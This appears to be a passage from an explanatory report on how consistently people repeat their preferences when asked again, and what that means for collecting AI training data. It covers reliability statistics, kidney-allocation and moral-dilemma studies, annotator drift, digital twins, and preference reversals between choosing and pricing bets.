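Dropouts need separate treatment. Suppose 100 people start, 80 return and 12 of those change their answer, a rate of 15% among those who returned. The rate for all 100 would be 12% if the 20 missing people would all have repeated their answers, and 32% if they would all have changed them. Jenke and King also gave a range when they reanalysed a 1948 election survey, in which between 11% and 33% of people changed their reported vote choice within a month.

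### Turning the answers into numbers

Suppose Ruth judges 100 pairs of drafts twice, and each pair has a gentler draft and a blunter one.

| | Gentler in round two | Blunter in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler in round one | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Blunter in round one | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which she gave the same answer twice, here 90%. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, this can overstate reliability when one answer dominates, because two sets of answers will then often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Researchers normally use it to compare two people, but Ruth's two rounds can take their place:

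kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Ruth chose the gentler draft 90% of the time in each round, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Her two rounds agreed 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82), or about 0.44. If she had split her choices evenly in both rounds, with the same 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.80.

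James uses the term "kappa paradox" for a low kappa alongside high agreement. An alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.88 for the same table. The table is more informative than either number because it shows that Ruth repeated 85 of her 90 gentler choices but only 5 of her 10 blunter ones. If the developer wants the assistant to learn when to be blunt, those ten blunter choices matter most.

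Kappa also depends on how the developer labels the options. If the developer randomly labels the drafts in each pair A and B, Ruth's answers will split about evenly between the two letters, and kappa will rise to about 0.80 even if her choices stay the same.

Boerstler and colleagues use response stability for questions asked many times. It is the share of a person's answers that match their most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 scores 80%. With two options, the score can't fall below 50%, so 60% is close to the worst possible result. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 62% if asked ten times and 75% if asked twice, so scores are not comparable when the question was asked a different number of times.

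Response stability is easy to confuse with the rate at which two answers differ. If a person picks A with a fixed probability p each time, independently, the probability that two answers differ is 2p(1-p), because the first can be A and the second B, or the reverse. If A is the person's usual answer, a disagreement rate of 10% therefore implies a p of about 0.95. Over many askings, this person's response stability would approach about 95%, so about 5% of the answers would differ from the usual one, roughly half the disagreement rate.

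Jenke and King found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked an identical question again. If everyone had the same chance of departing from their usual answer each time, that chance would be about 13%. Two studies could therefore report the same behaviour as 23% or 13% instability, depending on which figure they used.

Ratings need a different measure. Suppose Ruth scores four drafts 4, 5, 7 and 8 on Monday, then 2, 3, 5 and 6 on Thursday, when she is tired. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because every score fell by the same amount. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the drafts. Here the estimated variance is 3.33 between drafts and 2 between sessions, and there is no other error. The intraclass correlation is therefore 3.33 / 5.33, or about 0.63.

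One version of the intraclass correlation ignores uniform shifts between sessions and would again give 1. It is the right version if the developer only compares scores from the same session. If the developer pools scores from different days, the drafts Ruth saw on Thursday will look worse than equally good ones she saw on Monday, so 0.63 is the relevant figure. Averaging each draft's scores from two sessions halves the session variance and raises the coefficient to about 0.77.

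### How little a clean record proves

Suppose Ruth answers six questions twice and changes none of her answers. If her true rate of change were 39%, she would have about a 5% chance of changing none, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. This makes 39% the one-sided 95% upper bound on her rate of change. The bound falls slowly as the number of repeats grows.

| Independent repeats with no change | Upper bound on the true rate of change |
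|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

One changed answer in 30 repeats raises the bound from 10% to about 15%. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any measure of agreement, and for small repeat tests the interval matters more than the estimate.

The bounds also assume that the repeats are independent. Thirty repeat answers from a single evening share one occasion effect, so they give less information than thirty independent ones. One repeat from each of 30 vets would estimate how often vets in the group change their answers, but it would show almost nothing about Ruth.

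### Separating unreliable answers from real change

Two rounds can't show whether people answered carelessly or changed their minds. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise proposed a way to separate the two with three rounds. Random error lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same factor, however far apart they are. Real change builds up over time, so it does more to lower the correlation between the first and third rounds. If rel is the reliability of the answers and s is the stability of the underlying preferences between two rounds, then:

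r12 = rel × s12

r23 = rel × s23

r13 = rel × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves rel = r12 × r23 / r13.

Suppose several hundred vets rate, on three occasions, how early a message should state the survival odds. The correlations are 0.60 between consecutive rounds and 0.50 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 0.72. True stability is 0.60 / 0.72, or 0.83, between consecutive rounds, and 0.50 / 0.72, or about 0.69, between the first and third. So the vets' answers contain a good deal of noise, but their preferences also changed.

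The correlation r13 would also have been 0.60 if their preferences had not changed, and 0.36 if their answers had contained no noise.

In one example, Valera tested 74 adults on their knowledge of a family planning method before a training course, right after it and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, but the three-wave estimate of reliability was 0.98. On that estimate, the test was reliable, and the correlation was low because the course had changed what people knew.

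Heise's method assumes that reliability is the same in every round and that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in the next. The second assumption fails if people remember a mistaken answer and repeat it. The method also assumes that a person's next preference depends only on their current one. A vet who turns cautious after a complaint and later drifts back to her old view violates this assumption, because her first answer predicts her third better than her second answer does. A later variant by David and James Wiley lets reliability vary between rounds but assumes that the amount of error stays constant. For the middle round, it gives the same reliability as Heise's formula.

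*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the method to a large American survey that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was 0.92 for facts, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. But a few estimates exceeded 1, the maximum possible reliability, and one was 10. The estimate of 10 was for a question about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. The 2008 election had replaced those people, so answers from 2006 and 2010 were almost uncorrelated, and dividing by that near-zero correlation inflated the estimate.

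Plausible estimates can also be wrong. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) showed that these estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and that small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly. For the vets, an r13 of 0.45 would have put reliability at 0.80, and one of 0.55 would have put it at 0.65. With only a hundred vets, chance could easily move a correlation that far.

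The method also misses any change that everyone shares, because correlations compare people's relative positions. In Hout and Hastings's data, the share of people with hardly any confidence in banks rose from 15% to 42% in four years, yet the average stability estimate for that question was 0.72. If every vet became gentler by the same amount, the stability estimate would be 1 even though the right training target had moved. A developer should therefore compare the averages from each round as well as the correlations.

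A fourth round of ratings allows a partial check of Heise's model. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) points out that, under this model, correlations shrink towards zero as the gap between ratings grows. If the vets' preferences kept changing at the same rate, their first and fourth ratings should correlate at about 0.42. A correlation still near 0.50 would suggest that part of their preference doesn't change at all.

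But a model can pass this kind of check and still give a misleading estimate of reliability. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A four-wave version of the model fitted the counts very well and put their reliability at about 0.64. At that level, counting errors would account for more than a third of the variation, which seemed far too much for a published index. When they added a count from a second index for one of the years and used a different model, the estimate was about 0.94.

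Their explanation was that each chemist had a lasting tendency to publish, and that real output varied around it from year to year. The first model had treated this real variation as measurement error. In the same way, if Ruth really prefers short drafts on Thursdays, a three-wave analysis will count much of that preference as error. This does little harm if the target is her lasting preference, but the error doesn't show that she misread the question or that the developer wrote it badly.

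### Bad questions or missing preferences?

Political scientists have argued over this problem since Philip Converse's 1964 paper on non-attitudes. Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to Smith, answers two years apart typically correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5, and answers four years apart correlated about as strongly. In Heise's terms, this means low reliability and very little real change. For example, if all three correlations were 0.4, reliability would be 0.4 and stability would be 1.

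Converse concluded that some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. This fitted one question, on the government's role in housing and electric power, almost perfectly and the others roughly. Achen (1975) reanalysed the data and blamed nearly all the inconsistency on vague questions. Smith quotes him as calling measurement error "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents".

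The three-wave method can't distinguish Converse's account from Achen's, because both predict the same correlations. A reliability of 0.4 could mean that 40% of people have a fixed opinion and the rest are guessing, or that everyone has an opinion but the question measures it imprecisely. If Converse is right, the developer should discard the guessers' answers, but if Achen is right, it should keep everyone's answers and either write a clearer question or average several answers from each person.

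One way to test the two accounts is to compare well-informed people with everyone else on the same question. If its wording is the problem, both groups should waver about equally. Earlier studies of this kind gave mixed results, but they mostly measured general political knowledge. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, instead measured whether people knew where the candidates or parties stood on the issues they were asked about. Using a survey from 1972 and 1976, they combined four economic questions into one score to reduce measurement error. The scores from the two years correlated at 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and at 0.36 among those who got all four wrong. This is strong evidence against blaming the questions alone, though a question that is clear to people who follow the subject can still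 be vague to others.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. They argued that most people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind, which makes many survey answers constructed preferences. They cite a man who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was angry at people who cheated on welfare. He had opinions on the issue, and a clearer question would not have reconciled them.

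Jenke and King's experiments are evidence against parts of all these accounts. In four tests, improved wording made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. Putting the same priming question before both askings should have brought similar considerations to mind, but it made almost no difference either. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. About 45% didn't choose A all four times. Some may have been hedging on purpose, so this is weaker evidence of randomness than the hidden repeats.

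A developer can deal with its own data without settling the general argument. If Ruth wavers on a question that other vets answer consistently, the wording is probably clear enough, and the developer should find out whether she has a preference on the matter. If nearly all the vets waver on one question but answer the rest consistently, the developer should rewrite that question and test it again before discarding anyone's answers.

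## How often people repeat their answers, and what predicts a change

Suppose Ruth repeats 100 comparisons after a week and changes 12 of her answers. Whether that should worry the developer depends partly on how often other people change theirs. Researchers have measured this for moral choices, attitudes to risk and text labelling. People almost always give the same answer again on easy questions, but on close calls in the best-studied case, roughly one answer in eight goes against the person's own usual choice.

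### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people chose between kidney patients. They excluded people who answered fewer than 300 questions, which left 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second. The second study described each patient by the years of life a transplant would add, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, obesity, and the hours the patient could work after the transplant.

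Three of the six repeated pairs were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years and patient B 10, and A was also better placed on dependants, work and weight. Participants in the second study departed from their own usual answer no more than 1% of the time on the easy pairs, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three close calls. The abstract gives a wider range for controversial cases across both studies, about 10% to 18%.

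Consistency varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. On each close call, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while three or four picked their usual patient less than 60% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window that showed which patient they were about to give the kidney to. They went back less than 2% of the time on every repeated pair.

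The results fit well with survey research. If everyone departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, two answers to the same question would differ about 24% of the time. Some people are much steadier than others, which brings the expected figure down to about 20%. Jenke and King found an average difference rate of 23% across 53 surveys.

Keswani and colleagues used the same task with more people. The 404 participants they analysed completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and saw each of six repeated pairs twice per session. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was lowest on the easiest pairs.

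Both projects asked members of the public to choose between invented patients. Practising vets might change their answers less often, because they have faced their questions before, or more often, because they remember different owners on different days. The kidney figures give a developer a rough idea of what to expect, but a repeat test is still needed to find out how often Ruth changes her answers.

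### Whether people also change how they decide

Six repeated pairs show only a small part of how someone decides, so both research teams also used the other answers by fitting a separate statistical model to each session's choices. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices on the same large set of new pairs, and counted how often the predictions agreed. Keswani and colleagues correct this agreement for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does, and call the result model stability.

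In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, before any correction for chance. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. These figures suggest that people agree with themselves only slightly more than they agree with other people.

However, a model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise even when the person is consistent. To measure this imprecision, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always favoured whoever had waited longer, then whoever had more dependants, and so on down a fixed list. Models of these simulated participants agreed across sessions only 88.6% of the time. So about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement could come from having too few choices, leaving about 9 for real inconsistency. The comparison with strangers is also uneven, because the models of different people used all of each person's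 sessions and were therefore more precise.

Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (-0.12). They then divided the participants into four groups by splitting at the median on both response stability and model stability.

| Group | People | How their decisions changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
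| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | They did the same, but started by weighing more features |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | They kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | They weighed many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

A median split labels half the people unstable however consistent the whole sample is, so "unstable" here only means less stable than the other half. The measure of model stability sums the agreement between consecutive sessions, so someone who completed three sessions has two terms in the sum and someone who completed five has four. Unless the analysis adjusted for this, people who left early would look less stable.

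Most participants were in the first or last group because the two measures are positively correlated (0.65). Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because a person who answers partly at random will produce a different model each session without having changed their mind. The correction for chance agreement doesn't remove this effect. The 153 people in the last group may have revised their priorities several times, or they may have applied fixed priorities inconsistently.

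The groups also differed in how well an AI model could predict their choices. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. The networks made 16 more errors per 100 predictions in the doubly unstable group than in the doubly stable one. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on half of everyone's choices, pooled. The gap between the two groups shrank to 5 errors per 100, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

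Part of the 0.16 is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong 15% of the time. A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong preferences.

More worryingly, when Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in the doubly unstable group generally increased with the number of questions participants had answered since the training session. The trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. Changing preferences or growing boredom would produce this pattern, but slips at a constant rate would not.

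Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations for the two groups with unstable answers, but people's choices alone can't show which is right. If these people have not yet formed a preference, the developer should keep asking and train on what they eventually settle on. If they prefer to think through each case afresh because a life is at stake, the developer could train on their present answers and show them where those answers conflict.

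Asking people how they decide helps only a little. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched actual choices least well among the people with the steadiest answers, because they used few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was barely statistically significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

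### Dilemmas, risks and labels

People might change their kidney choices unusually often, since every choice harms somebody. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about another kind of dilemma. In each of six stories, an act would kill one person and save five. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

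The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, which is within the usual range for questionnaires about morality. About half of all ratings changed. Most changes were small, but on each dilemma an average of 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking that the agent should act and thinking that the agent should not. This share ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas, and more than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one.

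A third round, about a week later, tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected a reasoned change to last. But participants who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had nearly five times the odds of crossing it again. For example, if 10% of the other participants crossed it, about 35% of those who had crossed before would do so. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings. People may forget why they changed an answer, so the true share could be higher. Even so, most of the changes look more like wavering than reconsideration.

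The form of the question also matters. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined long-running surveys of 579,114 people, which contained 358 measures of willingness to take risks. Some measures ask people directly how willing they are. Others ask how often they do something risky, such as drink or smoke. Behavioural tasks have people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

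Estimated reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. It varied widely around these averages, especially for frequency questions, where it ranged from 0.18 for unethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the tasks' low reliability: a tightly structured task may leave little room for a person's usual tendencies, some people struggle with the arithmetic, and a reliable score requires many trials.

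Reliability measures how consistently a test tells people apart, so these figures are hard to compare with the kidney results. If every vet chose the gentler draft in 95% of comparisons, a test of gentleness would have low reliability, even though each vet's answers hardly changed.

The assistant will be writing specific messages, so Ruth's choices between specific drafts are closer to what the developer needs than her answer to a general question, such as how blunt she thinks messages should be. She would probably repeat the general answer more consistently, but what people report about themselves and what they choose in a task may be different things. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between the three kinds of risk measure, and poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Collecting more of Ruth's comparisons will give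 a steadier overall result.

People's answers change more when more time passes between tests. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated that retest correlations fell substantially as the interval grew from months to years, most clearly for the two kinds of self-report. Answers about willingness to take risks were most stable in middle age.

This matters most when someone may act on an old answer as final. In an advance directive, a person records which treatments they would refuse if they became too ill to speak for themselves. A doctor may have to rely on it years later. Rates measured over a week or two, mostly in people with nothing at stake, can't show how likely such an answer is to change. A serious illness may change what the person thinks is bearable, and the decision may be irreversible. An AI that advises on treatment should therefore consider when the patient gave the answer and what has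 happened since, and prompt the patient to review it while they still can.

People who label text for AI training also change their answers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people look for 20 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, in conversations aimed at teenagers. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. The total number of labels hardly changed (1,821 in the first round and 1,816 in the last), but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for a given technique. They kept 75% of the labels for the most clearly defined techniques and 41% for "liking", which is vaguer.

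Agreement between a person's answers in the two rounds averaged 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was higher for experts in psychology and communication (0.51) than for parents, teachers and teenagers (0.39). Agreement between different people was only about 0.32.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. When Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled conversations as examples, it identified techniques slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones (0.536 versus 0.521 on a measure of overlap with the correct set of techniques). The "correct" labels came from the same people's middle round, so the gain may partly reflect a shared convention they had developed by then. If Ruth's first session is also partly practice, averaging it with later sessions would dilute her better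 answers.

Within a single sitting, ratings change less. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI replies on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, in reverse order and with at least 12 other items in between. Out of 24 repeated ratings, people gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point. But a developer who treated every one-point change as a change of mind would conclude that these people changed their minds between a fifth and a third of the time, depending on what they were rating.

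### Signals that an answer may change

Repeating every question would at least double the number of questions people have to answer, so it would help to know which answers are likely to change. The best-supported predictor is how close the choice is for the person making it. A developer can estimate this without repeating a question, by fitting a model to the person's other choices and comparing the scores it gives the two options.

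Boerstler and colleagues did this for each participant. On the controversial pairs, participants answered more consistently when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger. The correlation was 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in response stability. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern for all six of their repeated pairs.

As the Bradley-Terry formula implies, answers vary more when two options are close in utility, even if the preference is fixed. A changed answer on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that Ruth has changed her mind. It is worth asking her a follow-up question if she changes her answer on a pair for which the model estimates a large gap in utility.

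Discarding the close calls would be a mistake because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, they are the most informative about where a person draws the line. If Ruth always wants a gentle message for a dying dog and a direct one for a broken claw, only the cases in between show where she would switch. She may also change her answer because she is consistently indifferent between the drafts, although the owner who receives the message may care which one is sent.

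Disagreement between people is an easier signal to collect. The kidney pairs that participants agreed on were also the ones where each person repeated their answer. A developer who already has one answer from each of 20 vets can use their disagreement to find the questions whose answers are likely to change, though it is less useful for identifying which vets will change their answers.

Response time is a weaker signal, and slower answers were, unexpectedly, the less stable ones. On the controversial kidney pairs, answers that matched a person's usual choice took a median of 6 seconds, and the others took a median of 8, probably because hard choices take longer. Discarding answers given in less than nine seconds would have left average stability in the second study almost unchanged, at 92.1% compared with 93.1%. Across people, the correlation between response time and stability was only -0.16,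 and the smaller first study found no significant correlation.

Response times also fall with practice. Markiewicz and colleagues' labellers took 6.6 minutes per conversation in the first round and 5.9 in the last. If Ruth takes 20 seconds over a comparison, the developer should compare that with her response times in the same part of the session.

The number of features a person weighs also predicts instability. Keswani and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 for someone who uses a single feature, rises as the weight spreads over more features, and reaches 1.39 for four equally weighted ones. In their regression, response stability was about 16 percentage points lower for people who weighed four features equally than for people who used one, with difficulty and response time held constant.

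This association looks strong, but it may not show what the developer wants to know, which is whether weighing many features makes a person's answers unstable. The researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's choices, and someone who chooses partly at random will seem to give a little weight to everything. Unstable answers could therefore produce high entropy, rather than the reverse.

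Boerstler and colleagues found that the number of features that differ between the options was a poor predictor of whether people would change their answer. In their second study, one easy pair and all three close calls differed on all five features. People repeated their answer 99% of the time on that easy pair and 86% to 88% of the time on the close calls. Options can differ on many features and still be easy to choose between if most of the differences favour the same option.

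There is much less evidence that stated confidence predicts a change, though it is the most obvious signal to collect because the developer can ask Ruth how sure she is. Boerstler and colleagues tested time, features and closeness as explanations for instability, but not confidence. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not ask about confidence either, but they did check whether growing confidence could explain the changes in their study, assuming it would push ratings towards the ends of the scale. Among changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% moved towards the nearer end, about what chance would produce.

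Markiewicz and colleagues recorded how certain people were of their labels. Certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5 between the two rounds, even though people replaced about a third of their labels. Confidence could still help predict which individual answers will change, since people may have replaced the labels they were least sure of. But high confidence the first time is a poor substitute for asking again.

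A developer can test whether Ruth's confidence predicts which answers she will change by recording it when she first answers, then asking her the same questions again. Suppose she changes 9 of the 30 answers she said she was unsure of and 2 of the 30 she said she was sure of. Her confidence would then be a good guide to which other questions to repeat. If she instead changed 6 of the unsure answers and 5 of the sure ones, the developer could stop asking how confident she is.

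These signals can't replace a repeat test, because none of them shows that a particular answer will last. They are more useful for choosing which questions to repeat. The developer should still repeat some questions chosen at random, or it will not find out when the signals fail.

### A person's own repeat rate as a yardstick

Repeat rates also help researchers judge digital twins, the AI models they increasingly build to imitate a particular person's answers. If a twin of Ruth matches 70% of her answers, that result may be poor or nearly as good as possible, depending on how often she repeats her own answers when asked again.

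Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made this comparison for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, and a language model used the transcript to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The participants answered the survey again two weeks later.

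The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1.0 means the twin matches a person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later.

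The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and reports accuracy before any division. The first column below gives that version's figures, and the other two are derived from them.

| Method of prediction | Answers matched | Divided by the repeat rate | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and the repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | |
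| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the repeat rate makes weak methods look good. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 75%. The last column is more useful to a developer because it shows only how much the twin improves on that guess. By that measure, a twin given the interview closes half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people repeat their own answers, while a twin given demographics closes almost none of it.

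A model can also match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose Ruth picks the gentler draft 85% of the time on some question, and her answers vary at random. Two of her answers will match 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A model that always predicts the gentler draft will match her 85% of the time, so its ratio will be 1.14. It has learned her usual answer, which is less noisy than any single answer she gives. A twin with a ratio of 1.0 may therefore still have more to learn about a person.

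Park and colleagues also report that, for survey questions with ordered answers, the twins' predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers. The correlation rose to 0.74 after correcting for how inconsistently both the people and the twins answered repeated questions. On that estimate, inconsistency explains some of the disagreement between the twins and the people, but not all of it.

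*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that other researchers can use to run similar tests. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, 88 of which they answered again two to four weeks later. Their repeat accuracy averaged 81.7%. Digital twins built from the data reached 71.7%, about 88% of the human figure.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' survey results, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit on numerical questions. If a person originally answered 50 on a 100-point scale, an answer of 60 scores 90%. Partial credit is sensible for ratings, but it raises the scores of uninformed guesses. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the middle would score 75%.

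Digital twins can also be accurate on average while missing how individuals differ. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with real people on a questionnaire about quantitative and intuitive skills. The average scores were similar, but scores varied less from one twin to another than from one person to another.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling simulated answers among the people they represent would leave every average unchanged but remove all information about individuals. Using Toubia and colleagues' data, they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins, which are LLM simulations of particular people, could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more background information improved some results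 but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers researchers needed.

If most vets prefer gentle messages, a twin of Ruth could match most of her answers without having learned anything specific to her. The developer should test the twin on questions where Ruth disagrees with other vets, and use only those where she gave the same answer when asked again later. Otherwise some of her apparent disagreements will be slips, and failing to predict them will lower the twin's score.

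## Asking the same question in a different form

A repeat test keeps the question the same, so it can't catch an answer that depends on how the developer asked. Suppose Ruth reads a three-line draft and a full-page draft about a cat with kidney failure. She picks the short one whenever she sees them side by side, but gives the long one a higher score whenever she rates them separately out of ten. Both answers would pass a repeat test, but a developer who collects comparisons would train a brief assistant, and one who collects scores would train a thorough one. This is a preference reversal, in which a person's preference between two options changes when only the way of asking changes.

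### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic case involves two bets. The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payouts are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of six pairs. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If prices and choices both reflect how much someone wants a bet, the bet a student chose should also get the higher price, but often it didn't.

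| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

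Lichtenstein and Slovic think reversals happen because people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough downward for the odds and the possible loss. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment. On average, students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average payout and the long shots $3.56 above theirs. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. Another group, asked for the most they would pay to buy each bet, priced the long shots at about their average payout and showed fewer reversals.

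The students weren't indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale, they rated their preference for the safe bet about equally strong whether they later reversed it (3.10) or not (3.06), so asking how strongly they felt would not have identified the reversals.

Another 14 students played the bets for money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least some pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student, who chose the safer bet all three times but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He explained that he had about a one-in-three chance of winning 1,600 points with the long shot, so 550 seemed right, and that he couldn't ask more than 400 for a bet that paid only 400. In *Response-Induced Reversals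 of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

Slips can't account for these results. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the chance of a slip when choosing, and s the chance of a slip when pricing. Slips alone would then produce the two kinds of reversal at these rates:

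chose safe, priced long shot higher = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)

chose long shot, priced safe higher = pr(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)s

Lichtenstein and Slovic solved these equations together with those for the consistent answers and found that p(1-p) would have to be about 0.295. That product cannot exceed 0.25, so no slip rates fit the table.

A developer can subtract the second equation from the first, which leaves (2p-1)(s-r). If Ruth slips equally often in both forms, this is zero, so slips will move her answers in each direction equally often. More switches in one direction would then suggest that the form of the question is affecting her answers. But suppose she truly prefers the shorter draft in 80% of pairs, and slips 5% of the time when choosing and 20% of the time when scoring. Between choosing and scoring, slips alone would produce 16 switches towards the longer draft per 100 pairs and 7 towards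 the shorter one. The developer can check for unequal slip rates by asking Ruth each form of the question twice. In this example, she would contradict herself on about 10% of pairs when choosing and 32% when scoring.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including that the students had no reason to take imaginary bets seriously, that they were indifferent between the bets, and that they distrusted experimenters who were psychologists. Grether and Plott recruited students from economics and political science classes, let them say they didn't care which bet they got, and paid some of them according to their answers. Reversals were at least as common when money was at stake.

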